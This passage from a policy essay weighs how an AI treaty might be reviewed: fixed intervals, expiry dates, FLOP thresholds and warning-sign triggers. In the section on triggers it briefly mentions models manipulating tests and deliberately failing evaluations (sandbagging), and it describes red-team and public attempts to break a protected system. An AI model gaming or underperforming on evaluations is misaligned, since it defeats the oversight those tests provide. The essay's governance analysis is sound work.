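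Finke's limit covers only computation, and Finke accepts that models would keep improving through better data and methods. The threefold rate would then apply more or less in full, so waiting five years for the first agreed revision is harder to defend.

Average rates of progress can also mislead. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery a month after a review would make the limit obsolete long before the next review, and no fixed review interval that governments could manage would prevent this.

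### Reviews already scheduled for AI

Several institutions already review AI on a timetable. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve three-year terms and produce a summary report every year. Governments are to discuss the report at an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, the dialogue has no power to set limits, and neither covers military uses.

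The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can adjust that threshold without a new law. As adopted in 2024, the Act grants this power for five years at a time and renews it automatically unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The threshold has no review date of its own, so the Commission can change it whenever technological developments make that necessary. The Commission must also consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and must report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that.

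The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio's team found that the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, so it published two interim updates, in October and November 2025. The first update came a little under nine months after the first edition, close to the interval calculated for chips.

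Experts can evidently report every few months, but governments cannot prepare and hold a full review conference that often. Frequent revision is therefore realistic only if a smaller body can change the treaty's numbers, as the Commission can. The full membership can then meet less often to consider whether the treaty still makes sense.

### The case for an expiry date

An end date would make it easier for governments to join. They would be giving up large and uncertain benefits to avoid a large and uncertain danger, and Finke expects their views of both to change faster than in most areas of policy. Koremenos's model predicts that cautious states in this position will prefer a fixed term. The United States has the most to lose from a freeze because its best models are, by Finke's estimate, about seven months ahead of China's. It might accept a five-year limit even if it would refuse a permanent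 one.

Bearce and colleagues found that fixed-term agreements took half as long to negotiate. If the same held for an AI treaty, which is far from certain, the time saved could be worth more than any clause the parties would have gained by negotiating longer, because the thresholds also become outdated during the talks.

An expiry date would also force governments to rethink terms that began as guesses. Scher and colleagues describe many of their own figures that way. After five years under the limits, the parties would know how the restrictions had affected safety research, how often inspectors had found hidden chips and which rules had caused needless trouble.

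An expiry date could also limit governments' power over their own citizens. MIRI's draft would have governments track researchers, restrict what they may study and inspect computing centres. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that uncontrolled superintelligence carries a much greater risk of tyranny. Legislatures often put time limits on emergency powers to guard against abuse, and citizens who doubt that a government will give such powers back have reason to want an expiry date in the treaty.

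### The case against

Scher and colleagues expect that making superintelligence safe could take decades. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. Finke rates the accuracy of an end date as low because the date does not show whether researchers have solved the problem.

Developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend its final years collecting data, designing models and building data centres, so that they could start training without limits on the day it expired. Thomas Graham feared the same behaviour under the NPT, but it would be easier to hide under an AI treaty, because the chips that run permitted models can also train forbidden ones. If chip sales kept growing at their present rate through a five-year term, the computing power sold each year would be about 98 times as great at the end as at the start. A limit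 on training would probably reduce demand, so the real figure would be lower, but the jump in capability after expiry could still be larger than any single step that would have happened without a treaty.

Finke answers that the parties might also have to restrict preparation, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. Finke also envisages raising the limit in stages instead of removing it all at once. MIRI's draft deals with the problem more directly by controlling chips as well as training.

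Companies would also know exactly when to lobby if the treaty had a known renewal date, which Finke describes as a point around which they could coordinate their pressure. Lobbying would continue under a permanent treaty, but its opponents would have to persuade a government to withdraw, whereas opponents of renewal would need only one important government to hesitate.

The most serious objection to an expiry clause is therefore that the limits lapse by default, so either of two rivals could end them by declining to extend them, as under New START. MIRI's draft has the opposite problem, because either government could keep an outdated ban in force by refusing to amend it.

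The better default depends on whether it is worse to keep the limits too long or to let them lapse too early. Scher and colleagues treat even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and on that view, keeping the limits a few years too long is clearly the smaller error. Someone who thinks the danger is remote and expects AI to produce new medicines would consider it the larger one. But keeping limits too long is usually easier to correct, because governments can lift a ban late and still get most of the benefits, while they may be unable to restore a limit once a dangerous model exists.

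The objections apply less to a modest first agreement. MIRI suggests that the United States and China might begin with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate verified limits. If an agreement to exchange notifications lapsed, the two governments would lose information, but there would be no backlog of banned projects ready to start. A fixed term therefore suits that stage much better than it suits a ban.

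### Fixed dates or warning signs

A treaty could also call for a review when specified events occur. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, argues that the United States and China should agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige developers to slow down or pause, rather than try to negotiate a permanent speed limit. These signs include a rapid increase in the share of AI research done by AI itself, increasingly skilful attempts by models to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power.

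Triggers like these would catch a sudden advance that a timetable would miss. They would also spare governments a conference when little had changed, and give both sides something narrower to agree on than the value of AI in general.

Developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. MIRI prefers FLOP thresholds for this reason, since anyone can estimate the computation in advance, and a dangerous model might be impossible to contain once it existed. Wagman tries to avoid the problem by choosing signs that appear earlier, so that restrictions take effect before a model reaches the dangerous ability. This works if abilities improve gradually, but much less well if they appear suddenly.

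The tests are a weak foundation. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter a model's results considerably, and that Britain's AI safety institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them may not be able to help a beginner do so. If a model could recognise a test and fail it on purpose, a low score would no longer be reassuring.

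Results also depend on who does the testing. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the parties to a treaty had relaxed its limits after the first result, they would have had reason to reverse that decision within a week.

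Using incidents as the trigger would avoid some of these difficulties, because governments can count events that have already happened. One database listed 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately, and having few incidents under strict limits would reveal little about what would happen if the limits were lifted.

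Governments cannot dispute that a fixed date has arrived. With a threshold, even if the tests were good, they would have to agree that it had been crossed. A state whose own laboratory appeared to have crossed it would have a strong incentive to dispute the result, and the talks on autonomous weapons have shown how long governments can argue over a definition.

A treaty can combine scheduled reviews with triggers, and MIRI's draft already contains parts of both. Its technical body can test new models to see whether the thresholds need to change, and it can pause a training run that shows worrying abilities. But the draft doesn't list results that would oblige anyone to act. An annex could name a few, drawn from Wagman's signs, and provide that if any of them occurred, the Executive Council would have to meet at once and the threshold would fall until both members agreed to raise it again.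 Either government could then keep the threshold low by withholding its consent, so the lower threshold could remain for months after a false alarm. Scheduled reviews would still be needed to address slower changes that didn't activate a trigger, and to decide whether the warning signs were the right ones.
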